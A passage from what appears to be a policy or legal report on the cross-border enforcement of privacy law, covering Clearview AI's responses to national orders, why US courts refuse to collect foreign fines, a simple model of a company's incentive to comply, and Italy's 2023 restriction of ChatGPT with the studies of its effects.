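It is hard to credit the orders themselves with these withdrawals, because press coverage and the opening of investigations came first, and both probably mattered. A police force has reason to avoid a product that its own country's regulator is investigating, since the force has to answer for its own use of the data. The orders did, however, make it harder for Clearview to come back. British Columbia's order prohibits it from offering the service there, and the province's Court of Appeal refused to treat the ban as unnecessary just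 because the company had already left, according to Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026). The Dutch authority declared it illegal for Dutch organisations to use Clearview and warned them of "hefty fines".

Clearview also lost little business by leaving. It gave up some trial users and a few paying customers, such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but its main business was in the United States. Solomon reported that Clearview had secured $9 million in US government contracts and counted US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among its top clients. Withdrawing helped it challenge the regulators' jurisdiction, since it could now say that it had no customers in their countries. Those challenges have so far failed in Canada and the UK, but they gave the company several years' delay.

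The orders were of limited benefit to the people in the photographs. Once Clearview stopped selling to European police, an officer in Warsaw could no longer use its service to identify the Polish rower from her regatta picture, but a client in the United States still could. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia found that after July 2020 Clearview kept collecting faces from around the world, including British Columbia, to build up its database. Its crawlers copy pictures regardless of where the people in them are. Clearview could therefore easily stop selling in one place, but to stop collecting there it would have had to change how its product worked.

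### Why the Australian regulator stopped

The Australian order of October 2021 required Clearview to stop collecting images from people in Australia and to delete the ones it had. Clearview appealed the following month. In May 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal found that the company had breached two of Australia's privacy principles, and it planned a further hearing on what Clearview should have to do about the breaches. Clearview withdrew its appeal on 8 August 2023, before that hearing. The withdrawal left the original order in force.

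A year later the regulator, the OAIC (2024), announced that it would take no further action for the time being. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said she had considered whether to "invest further resources" in the case. She noted that her office had already investigated Clearview, as had regulators in at least three jurisdictions, and that the company faced a class action in the United States. She stressed that the order still stood.

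These reasons do not show that Clearview had complied. Kind had told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the question was "not easily answered", because the company was not present in Australia and checking its database was a technical matter. Brandon How's news report *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach* notes that Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, had said earlier that year that it was impossible to tell whether an Australian was in any of its images. The other investigations did little to help, since none had got Australians' faces removed from the database.

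Internal emails released in the OAIC's *BE24-005* show that the next step would have been to ask a court to enforce the order. The office's lawyers estimated that this would cost A$550,000 if Clearview fought the case and A$210,000 if it did not. The office would first have needed a court's permission to serve the papers abroad, which had taken about two months in a case against Meta. If Clearview took part, a judgment might take at least one to two years. The lawyers wrote that they had considered all of this in making their recommendation, and another email mentioned the office's "reduced budgetary environment". The public statement did not give the estimates, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision, but they are consistent with the commissioner's remark about resources.

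The staff also had reason to doubt that the company had much money. They circulated a summary of press coverage of the nationwide American class action over Clearview's use of people's faces. The retired judge who mediated the case doubted that the company could stay solvent until the end of a trial. Negotiations in 2022 had failed because Clearview, which the Seventh Circuit called "an undercapitalized start-up", could not make a large immediate payment. The parties then agreed that the class would get the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. The court set that settlement aside in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who stood to receive the least.

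Lawyers had estimated that the stake could be worth more than $50 million, which would value the whole company at a little over $200 million. The EU fines come to about half of that, so regulators might have struggled to collect them in full even if the company had been willing to pay. A regulator that mainly wants the photographs deleted may therefore gain little from a larger fine.

The OAIC chose to direct its effort elsewhere. Kind said that Clearview's practices were troubling and increasingly common because of the drive to develop generative AI, and promised guidance for companies that train such models. That may be a sensible use of a small budget, since guidance can influence many developers with a presence in Australia. But it also means that a company without one only had to wait for the regulator to stop pursuing it.

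### Can Clearview tell whose faces it holds?

Clearview's main practical defence is that it cannot obey a national deletion order. Solomon quotes Ton-That as saying that nobody can determine from a public photograph alone whether a person has French citizenship, "and therefore it is impossible to delete data from French residents."

It is true that a face does not show a person's citizenship, but the GDPR's reach depends on where people are. Clearview also has more than the face to work with, because it stores the link, title and description of the page each picture came from, and some pictures include data about where they were taken. What Clearview did in Illinois is the best test of how useful this information is.

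Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act generally requires private companies to get consent before they collect data such as face vectors. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other organisations sued Clearview under it in May 2020. Clearview argued, much as it later did abroad, that the Illinois court had no jurisdiction over it. The court rejected this argument, and Clearview settled in May 2022 without admitting liability. Two of its promises in the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* are directly relevant to the claim of impossibility.

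- **The photo filter.** For five years, Clearview must keep photographs out of its search results if a geotag shows that somebody uploaded them in Illinois or if other metadata places them there.
- **The opt-out form.** Illinois residents can send Clearview a picture of themselves. Clearview must then use it to block search results that show them and to avoid collecting more photographs of them, as far as it is able.

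Clearview had the filter before the settlement, which obliges the company to "maintain" it. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* also describes the filter as a continuation of current measures. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, the province's commissioner had asked about the Illinois measures before making his order in December 2021. Clearview therefore already had a way to sort photographs by place when it was telling regulators elsewhere that it could not comply.

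The filter works by location, so it would catch a tourist's selfie in Chicago but miss a Chicagoan photographed on holiday in Florida, along with any picture that has no location data. The opt-out covers a particular person's pictures wherever they come from, but only if that person has heard of Clearview and is willing to send it a photograph. To recognise that person in new pictures and exclude them, Clearview has to keep a vector of the same face the person wants it to forget. The settlement forbids Clearview to use those photographs and vectors for anything else, except to meet its duties to disclose evidence in litigation.

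A filter of this kind, applied to Poland, would remove the rower's regatta photograph only if the club's file still recorded where it was taken. An opt-out would work better for her if she knew about it. Clearview could probably go further than it did in Illinois, for example by leaving out pages with Polish web addresses or captions in Polish. This would still fail to remove many people in Poland and would remove some people elsewhere. So Clearview is right that it cannot identify everyone a national law protects, but wrong if it means it can do nothing for them.

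British Columbia's commissioner ordered Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of people in the province without their consent and to delete those it had. When he asked why it could not take steps like those in Illinois, Clearview told him that it couldn't but did not say why, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia. Clearview also objected that even the Illinois measures would not "ensure compliance" with the commissioners' recommendations, Biometric Update reported. That objection would be fair if the order demanded complete deletion, but it is weak because the order requires only best efforts.

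Courts in British Columbia and Alberta sided with the provinces' privacy commissioners. British Columbia's Supreme Court held that the commissioner could reasonably reject Clearview's "bald assertion" that it could not do in the province what it had agreed to do in Illinois. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2026 that "best efforts" was precise enough to enforce, as Carters explains. Alberta's commissioner had, in effect, told Clearview to do the same for Alberta, according to Mondaq. An Alberta court upheld that order in 2025, although it also struck restrictive wording from the province's privacy regulation. The court considered Clearview's inability to separate Albertans from everyone else a problem of the company's own making, and Clearview had 50 days to report on its compliance, Canadian Lawyer reported.

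Clearview continued to resist. In April 2026 it asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal the British Columbia case, and both sides had filed their arguments by early June, according to the docket in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). Burt reported that Clearview argued in London that a deletion order could end its business. That would be true if Clearview could remove people in the UK only by deleting everyone. With a filter and an opt-out, it could remove some people in the UK and keep operating, although it would not fully comply with an order to delete them all.

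Even in Illinois, Clearview kept most of what it had. In its settlement with the ACLU, it agreed to delete its older face vectors, but the same clause allows it to create them again under an exemption in state law, which Clearview says it qualifies for. It also could not delete the old vectors immediately, because other lawsuits required it to preserve them as evidence. The settlement had a greater effect on its customers. It bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the database, and it barred Clearview from giving Illinois police access for five years. Clearview also agreed to spend $50,000 on advertising the opt-out and to pay $250,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

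Six private organisations sued Clearview in an American court and obtained money and changes to its search engine that no foreign regulator is known to have won. The court kept the power to enforce the settlement. Clearview's obligation to filter Illinois photographs expires in May 2027.

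## Can an order be enforced against a company with no assets in the country?

A country usually has no legal means of forcing a company without local assets to obey an order. Poland, for example, can take an unpaid fine from a developer's Polish bank account, but if all the developer's property is in the United States, Poland needs the help of an American court, and American courts do not collect other governments' fines. Regulators have looked for other ways to apply pressure, such as pursuing a company's directors or customers, but their leverage still depends mainly on how much local business the company could lose.

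### Why American courts refuse

A state may legislate about conduct abroad, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and it applies to inspections as well as to fines. Polish officials would therefore need the US government's consent to inspect a developer's office in San Francisco. An invitation from the company would not be enough, concludes Kastlová (2024) in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*. Kastlová wrote the report for the European Data Protection Board, which wanted to know how the Dutch authority could collect a fine in the United States.

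To collect, a foreign regulator would have to persuade an American court to recognise its decision, which would then have the same force as a domestic judgment. American courts readily recognise foreign judgments in ordinary commercial disputes, but they have long made an exception for penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court treated a judgment as penal if it was meant to punish a wrong against the public rather than give an injured person a remedy. Courts have justified the exception by saying that they should not advance a foreign government's interests, and that reviewing its public policy could offend it.

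Recognition is mostly a matter of state law, and most states have adopted a model statute on it. By April 2024, 29 states, including California, Delaware and New York, had the newer version, and nine others had only the older one. Both versions exclude fines. Section 3(b) of the newer one, NCCUSL's *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2005), excludes "a fine or other penalty" even if the judgment is otherwise final and enforceable. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2008) uses the same words. In states with neither version, case law leads to the same result.

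The model statute leaves courts free to recognise other judgments out of comity, but Kastlová knew of no American court that had enforced a foreign fine on this ground. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, wrote in 1987 that courts "are not required" to enforce foreign fines. In the 2018 edition, it wrote that courts do not enforce them unless a statute or an international agreement authorises it.

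The closest case to a privacy fine involved Yahoo. A French court ordered the company to keep users in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia and threatened it with a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the orders unenforceable. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found the dispute premature, partly because it was unclear whether Yahoo had violated the orders. But the judges wrote that it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce a penalty if the French court imposed one. They pointed out that the money would go to the French government rather than compensate the groups that had sued.

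A GDPR fine is hard to present as compensation, because the money goes to the state and Article 83 requires fines to be dissuasive. American courts look at a fine's purpose, so calling it civil or administrative would not help.

An earlier study, the EDPB's *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023), gave regulators more hope by suggesting that the American "act of state doctrine" seemed to allow courts to recognise foreign government acts. Contractors wrote the study in 2021, and it does not represent the Board's official position. Kastlová calls the suggestion misleading. The doctrine prevents American courts from questioning what a foreign government does on its own territory. A regulator that wants money from a company in New York wants something done on American territory, so the doctrine does not apply.

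Like US courts, English courts decline to enforce foreign penal, revenue and other public law, and most other countries seem to have a similar rule. Even if the ICO won its case against Clearview in the Court of Appeal, it would still have no obvious way to collect £7.5 million in New York.

### Deletion orders, costs and compensation

An order to delete photographs is not a fine, and American courts recognise some foreign orders that are not about money, but only if they are not punishments. The American court also chooses the remedy under its own law, so it could recognise a Polish decision but decline to order deletion.

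The company could also object that it had too little connection with Poland. American courts will not recognise a judgment from a country that, by their own standards, lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Kastlová doubts that collecting and republishing public data about Europeans would be a sufficient connection. The company might lose this objection if it took part in the foreign proceedings without raising it. A company in Clearview's position therefore has a legal reason not to answer letters from Europe, although nothing shows that this was Clearview's reason. The company could also argue that the order conflicts with the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

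US courts have enforced some claims by foreign authorities. In 2001 an Arizona court enforced a Canadian judgment that required a man to pay a securities regulator nearly $500,000 in investigative costs. The regulator had found that he committed fraud, but the money was not a penalty. In 1962 a New York court enforced a German administrative order to repay a compensation award. The recipient had not challenged the order in Germany, but the court found it sufficient that he could have. A data protection authority could try to recover the costs of an investigation on the same reasoning, if its national law allowed it to claim them. The sum would normally be far below the fine, and the company could still dispute jurisdiction.

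The Polish rower might have a better claim than the regulator. If a Polish court awarded her compensation for actual harm, an American court could treat the award as a private remedy and enforce it. But she would face the same arguments about jurisdiction and free speech, and one person's loss from a regatta photograph would rarely justify the legal costs. Kastlová suggests that authorities consider referring complainants to the courts when they cannot collect a fine.

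### No treaty fills the gap

The 2019 Hague Convention on the recognition of foreign judgments in civil or commercial matters would not help regulators much even if the United States ratified it, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy. The convention took effect for the EU in September 2023. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it when Kastlová wrote in April 2024.

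Other agreements cover parts of enforcement. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies move personal data from the EU to the United States, makes an American company's promise to follow certain privacy principles enforceable under American law. But it binds only companies that choose to join, and it does not provide for collecting European fines. A 1977 European convention lets authorities deliver administrative documents abroad, which would have helped the Greek regulator that could not serve its decision on Clearview. Only ten countries have ratified it, and neither Greece nor the United States is among them.

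Kastlová's *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (2026), submitted in September 2025, draws on answers from 18 authorities in the European Economic Area and in countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate. None reported a binding bilateral agreement on enforcement. Half had cooperated formally with an authority outside the area at most once in five years. About a third, nearly all of them European, said they would benefit from help in enforcing decisions against companies outside their jurisdiction. An updated version of the Council of Europe's data protection convention contains fuller rules on cooperation, but it had only 33 of the 38 ratifications it needed.

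Kastlová recommends that governments negotiate treaties on mutual recognition or assistance with enforcement, which regulators cannot do themselves. Competition authorities already benefit from intergovernmental agreements with detailed rules on investigative help. These could serve as models, although helping a foreign investigation is a smaller commitment for a state than collecting a foreign fine.

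### What regulators can try instead

Most foreign companies must appoint a local representative under Article 27 of the GDPR. The representative receives the regulator's letters, keeps records of the company's processing and must provide information on request, but it does not have to pay the company's fines. Mondaq reported that the EDPB made this clear when it finalised its guidelines on territorial scope. Greece could have delivered its decision to a representative, but it still could not have collected the fine from one.

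Regulators have enforced the Article 27 duty to appoint a representative. The Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's contact details, €525,000 for not having one. That fine prompted the EDPB's questions to Kastlová, who concluded that an American court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it because it was a penalty and no American privacy law contained a similar duty. A company with no assets in the EU can therefore ignore the fine as well as the duty.

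The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer in the United States, has had mutual assistance agreements with the Irish authority since 2013 and the Dutch authority since 2019. It can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, which a European regulator cannot do in the United States. The agreements are voluntary, and the Dutch one covers only practices that both countries prohibit. American law also requires the FTC to consider whether the foreign agency would provide similar help in return, whether helping would serve the American public interest, and whether the conduct threatens many people.

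The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will not collect a European fine, so a referral works only if the agency brings its own case under American law. Such a case could still achieve more than the fine, because the FTC has made companies delete personal data and the algorithms they trained on it. Cooperation between regulators has worked best for investigations. The British and Canadian authorities shared the work of gathering evidence when they jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2024 and 2025, but neither needed the other to collect its penalty.

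When the Dutch authority fined Clearview in September 2024, the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable and fine them. According to PPC Land, directors can be liable if they know about the violations, have the authority to stop them, and consciously accept them by failing to act. The outcome of the inquiry is unclear.

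A fine on a director who lives in New York would face the same objection as a fine on the company. But a director may own property in Europe, travel there, or later seek a job at a company that does business there. Personal liability could therefore matter to someone who runs a company with no European assets. It would be easier to prove against Clearview's directors than against those of most companies, because several regulators have told Clearview in published decisions that its conduct is illegal.

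The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview on 28 October 2025. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), noyb said the company's executives could be held personally liable and jailed under Austria's criminal provisions. Article 84 of the GDPR allows member states to add their own penalties, and noyb relies on section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, according to Particle.news' *Noyb Files Criminal Complaint in Austria Targeting Clearview AI*. Filing a complaint does not itself start a prosecution, and it is unclear whether prosecutors have opened a case.

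A prosecution would let the authorities request evidence that regulators cannot get. The EU and its member states have agreements with the United States on legal assistance in criminal matters, but an administrative regulator can use them only if it expects the case to lead to a prosecution. Poland's treaty requires help even if the conduct is not a crime in the United States, while the Czech treaty allows a refusal in some such cases. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, pointed out that "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes". The comparison slightly favours his case, because every country criminalises bike theft while many do not criminalise scraping photographs. Executives may worry more about being arrested on a trip to Europe than about a request for documents.

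**Local customers.** A regulator can act against a foreign company's customers in its own country without help from abroad. Fortune (2021) reported that Sweden's privacy authority had found the Swedish police's use of Clearview illegal, and the Dutch authority later warned organisations in the Netherlands not to use it. This is the most dependable substitute because the customers have offices and bank accounts in the regulator's country. It can deprive a company of sales, but it cannot remove anyone's photograph from a database in the United States. It also has no effect on a company without local customers, and Clearview told Fortune in 2021 that it had never had a contract with any customer in the EU.

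### The American government's response

Besides declining to collect foreign fines, the United States has said it may respond to them with tariffs. On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), which accuses foreign governments of having "increasingly exerted extraterritorial authority over American companies", particularly technology companies. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), the White House says the administration will consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines, practices and policies.

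The memorandum mainly targeted taxes on digital services. According to Regfollower, it included plans to renew trade investigations into those taxes. But its scope is wide enough to include privacy law, and the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reads it that way in *Presidential Memorandum on Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*. According to the fact sheet, tariffs would only be considered, so a European regulator that fines an American developer cannot know in advance whether they will follow.

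The memorandum makes little difference to a company like Clearview, which could already ignore its fines. It matters more for American companies with large European businesses, because European regulators can collect fines from them. Retaliation would fall on uninvolved exporters in the regulator's country. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act independently, so they should not take tariffs into account. But governments set the authorities' budgets and would have to negotiate any treaty on enforcement. A US administration that describes foreign fines as extortion is unlikely to agree to collect them, and the FTC may be less willing to help against an American company.

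### A simple model of leverage

A company has a financial reason to comply with an order if complying costs less than the penalty that the state can really collect plus the value of the market that the company would lose:

*C < P + M*

*C* is the cost of complying, *P* is the collectable penalty for disobeying, and *M* is the profit the company would lose if the state closed its market. *P* should include only penalties that the company can avoid by complying. The company owes a fine for past conduct whatever it does next, so such a fine gives it no direct reason to change, although it may show that the regulator is serious. By complying, Clearview could have avoided the conditional €5.1 million that the Dutch authority added to its fine, but the authority had no way to collect the money.

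The figures below are invented. Both companies face an order to stop using certain personal data, with a €20 million penalty if they disobey.

| Invented figures | Firm A, no local sales | Firm B, large local sales |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on paper | €20 million | €20 million |
| Collectable penalty, *P* | €0 | €20 million |
| Market it would lose, *M* | €0 | €300 million |
| Total it stands to lose, *P + M* | €0 | €320 million |
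| Cost of complying, *C* | €10 million | €40 million |
| Cheaper choice | Ignore the order | Comply |

Firm A would pay none of the penalty, so it would ignore the order even if the regulator raised the amount to €200 million. Firm B would comply even if it had no assets to seize, because access to the market alone is worth more to it than the cost of complying. But if the order required Firm B to rebuild its models at a cost of €400 million, it would do better to leave the market. A regulator can therefore expect to get inexpensive changes, such as a clearer notice or a way to object, more easily than changes that threaten the company's main product.

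A company with a small local business would often do best to leave the country. Suppose it earns €3 million there, has no assets there and would have to spend €10 million to comply. Leaving would cost it €3 million and satisfy an order to stop selling. It would not satisfy an order to delete data, but the regulator would have no local business left to restrict. Consistent with this, Clearview withdrew from several countries and kept its photographs.

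Local sales give the regulator leverage only if the state can stop them. Weingarden, a privacy officer, imagines a man called Joe who runs a website from his home in California for European users only. Joe has no assets in the EU, and a regulator there fines him €20 million. He can still keep his European users unless somebody there cuts him off, for example by blocking his website, stopping payments to him or having app stores remove his product.

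The company's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the state is to act. If *q* is the probability that disobedience would cost it the market, the condition becomes *C < P + qM*. Firm B would comply if *q* were above (40 − 20) / 300, or about 7%. A regulator in a large market can therefore succeed with a threat that it will probably not carry out. American tariffs could weaken the threat by making European governments more reluctant to exclude an American company, but Firm B would still comply unless *q* fell below about 7%.

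The model leaves out some pressures to comply that do not depend on collecting a fine. Azzi (2018), in *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope*, argued that the EU would have to rely more on damage to companies' reputations, their own incentives to comply and the rules on transferring data abroad than on direct enforcement. A director's fear of arrest also matters more than its effect on the company's accounts would suggest. However, a company that gives way to one regulator may expect the same demand from many others, which makes complying more burdensome.

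A company's future plans can also give it a reason to comply. Suppose Firm A sees a 10% chance that it will later want to enter a European market worth €150 million, or sell itself to a company already there, and that a record of disobedience would prevent either. Ignoring the order then has an expected cost of €15 million, more than the €10 million cost of complying. So a young company that has no European sales but hopes to have some one day might obey a regulator that cannot collect anything from it.

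## What did Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in 2023 achieve?

Within four weeks of the urgent order from Italy's Garante, OpenAI had explained publicly how it trained its models on personal data, given people across Europe a way to object, and started asking users in Italy their age. It did not have to delete its training data or change a model. OpenAI was only beginning to set up a company in Ireland at the time, so the Garante might have had as much trouble collecting a fine from it as European regulators had collecting fines from Clearview.

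### The leak and the order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its decision at the end of the investigation. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. Three days later it reported the leak to the data protection authority in Ireland, where it was setting up its European subsidiary, and assumed this authority would tell the others. The Garante received no notification and opened its inquiry after reading about the leak in the press.

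The Garante's president signed Decision 112 alone on 30 March, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. In the decision, the Garante (2023) raised the three objections already described and a fourth, that OpenAI gave no information to users or to the people whose data it had collected. The fourth was overstated, because OpenAI did have a privacy policy for users, though it was only in English and easy to miss when signing up. OpenAI told non-users nothing about training.

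The order restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Some people called the order a block, but Azzollini (2023) objected in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that it did not require OpenAI to close the service. Still, OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for people in Italy without processing what they typed, and it cut off Italian internet addresses on 31 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

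Read literally, the order applied to data about everyone in Italy, including people who did not use ChatGPT but whose names OpenAI had scraped from the web. Closing the service to Italian users did not stop OpenAI from processing non-users' data, because somebody in France could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan. The Garante's press release of 12 April 2023, *ChatGPT*, described the order more narrowly, as a limit on processing Italian users' data. The Garante addressed non-users in the conditions it set for the service's return.

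### Nine conditions

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, spoke to the Garante by video on 5 April, and then asked it in writing to withdraw the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), also called Decision 114, set nine conditions instead. The Garante would suspend the order while continuing its investigation if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and the service returned the same day.

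| Condition | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain training to users and non-users | Published a notice and a help page | On the public website |
| 2. Let non-users object to training | Provided an online form and an email address | Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false output about them, or have data erased if correction is impossible | Said it was still researching correction; accepted requests for erasure | Europe |
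| 4. Show the privacy notice before registration, and to existing users on their return | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a window for returning users | Links on the public website; window in Italy |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | Cited legitimate interest | Privacy policy |
| 6. Let users object to training on their chats | Provided an opt-out | Europe |
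| 7. Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a confirmation | Italy |
| 8. Plan a system to verify ages by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Hired an outside company | Italy |
| 9. Run an information campaign, agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement | Italy |

The tools for objecting to OpenAI's use of personal data spread furthest. Decision 114 required them "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI offered them across Europe. In its statement on the service's return, quoted by VelvetMag (2023), the Garante said that some measures also reached people outside Europe. The order protected only people in Italy, but because of it the Polish rower could also object to OpenAI's use of her regatta picture. She would have had to find the form herself, though, since the information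 campaign ran only in Italian media.

The effect of an objection was less clear. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) checked that the link to the form worked, but could not tell whether anything happened inside the system afterwards, or whether a request would remove data that OpenAI had already used for training. OpenAI warned in its privacy notice that the technical complexity of its models might prevent it from correcting an error, and told people to ask for deletion instead. If ChatGPT falsely said that the rower had served a doping ban, she could ask OpenAI to stop it from producing information about her, but could not count on a corrected answer.

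**Age checks.** In Decision 114, the Garante asked for an age gate that would exclude minors based on the age they gave. OpenAI's version blocked anyone who gave an age under 13 but admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's consent. Returning users confirmed that they met the requirements by clicking a button, according to The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy*. Any child could click it, but the Garante let the service return on this basis.

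Real age verification took longer. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante five options, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and pointed out that European regulators had no common position. The Garante told OpenAI to choose. On 29 September, a day before the system was due to start, OpenAI said it had hired the age-checking company Yoti. After a short trial, OpenAI settled on three methods: a selfie from which software estimates the user's age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary card transaction. Yoti would tell OpenAI only the result and a session number.

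OpenAI's citing of legitimate interest as a legal basis did not settle whether its earlier training had been lawful. The Garante later alleged that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first draft of OpenAI's data protection assessment dated from February 2023, and its assessment of legitimate interest had no date.

OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch, because it had no EU office, offered nothing to people there and did not monitor them. It argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and came under the law only when people in the EU began using it as a service. The imaginary company in Seoul could make the same argument. If OpenAI was right, a developer could complete its training outside the GDPR and would have to justify only its use of the data after entering the market. The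 Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later annulled the fine.

OpenAI came closest to defying the Garante over the information campaign. On 15 May it bought space in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and *La Repubblica* ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected strongly because Decision 114 required OpenAI to agree the content with it, and OpenAI had not. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that these plans did not meet its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

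During its investigation, the Garante also obtained information about how OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it filtered out sites with large amounts of personal data, but could not exclude all personal information in advance because the model needed it to learn how language works and to answer questions. The Garante published these answers with some passages removed.

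### Why OpenAI complied so quickly

Clearview had ignored an order from the same authority a year earlier, but it had no Italian business to protect. OpenAI wanted to operate in Italy and could meet the authority's conditions by adding notices, forms and an age check.

The order also led OpenAI to cut off Italian users, so the company began losing its Italian market immediately and had to comply to get it back. It could instead have kept the service open and risked a fine, along with the criminal penalties mentioned in Decision 112.

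OpenAI probably stood to lose more in the rest of Europe than in Italy. Authorities in France, Spain and Germany announced investigations between 11 and 24 April, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI was opening an Irish subsidiary, so it had good reason to avoid a series of national orders. This may also explain why it gave the new tools to all Europeans, since building them only for Italy would have invited other countries to demand the same.

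The Garante could act alone because OpenAI did not yet have a main establishment in the EU, and so had no lead authority there. If there had been a lead authority, the Garante would normally have had to work through it or use the GDPR's urgency procedure.

The conditions were also easy to meet. OpenAI met the first seven in 17 days, and Lewis Silkin noted that the company last updated its privacy notice the day before the service returned. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model or discard a dataset. The condition that could have been hardest to meet, correcting false output, allowed erasure where correction was technically impossible. A demand to remove every Italian's data from the model would have given OpenAI a much stronger reason to leave the Italian market.

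### What programmers and investors did during the block

Economists used the block as a natural experiment. It came without warning and affected one country, so they could compare Italy with its neighbours before and after.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the restriction, then recovered. Releases were rare, at about 2.4% of users a day, and broader measures of coding showed no significant change. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

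They also found that people looked for ways round the block. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches for virtual private networks were 52 percentage points higher on Google's scale than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher than predicted over the week. Anyone who reached ChatGPT this way was still giving OpenAI their data, without the protections the Garante was demanding.

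Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task) on a given day.

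Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing any output on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. When they had ChatGPT, these users may have lost time to errors in its code that they could not recognise, or it may have distracted them.

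The change of result is a reason not to quote the 50% figure as the loss caused by the order. Even the larger study covers only four days before Easter and only published code. It uses account age as a proxy for experience and does not show who had been using ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available. The study examined the ChatGPT of 2023, so it provides little evidence about what programmers would lose today.

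Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 similar companies elsewhere in the EU and the UK. In the industries whose tasks ChatGPT seemed best able to do, such as information and professional services, Italian companies lost about 9% relative to their counterparts over the four weeks. Smaller and newer companies lost about 7% relative to larger and older ones.

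The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so the study found a shift in value between companies and no measurable loss to the economy. The exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The researchers suggest that investors had lost confidence in how Italy would regulate AI, but a lack of recovery would also be expected if something other than the block had lowered the share prices. The researchers tried to rule this out, for instance by checking that the same companies had not fallen when the credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in 2022. Still, 9% is a large loss from four weeks without a chatbot that had been public for only four months. The study also measured how useful ChatGPT could be to an industry, without showing that the companies used it.

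The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports in its abstract that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The abstract does not mention the 9% fall. The comparison between analysts is more convincing than that figure because both groups followed the same companies through the same events.

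These studies estimate what people lost without ChatGPT, but not the value of the notices, the right to object or the age checks, so they cannot show whether the order did more harm than good.

### The European task force

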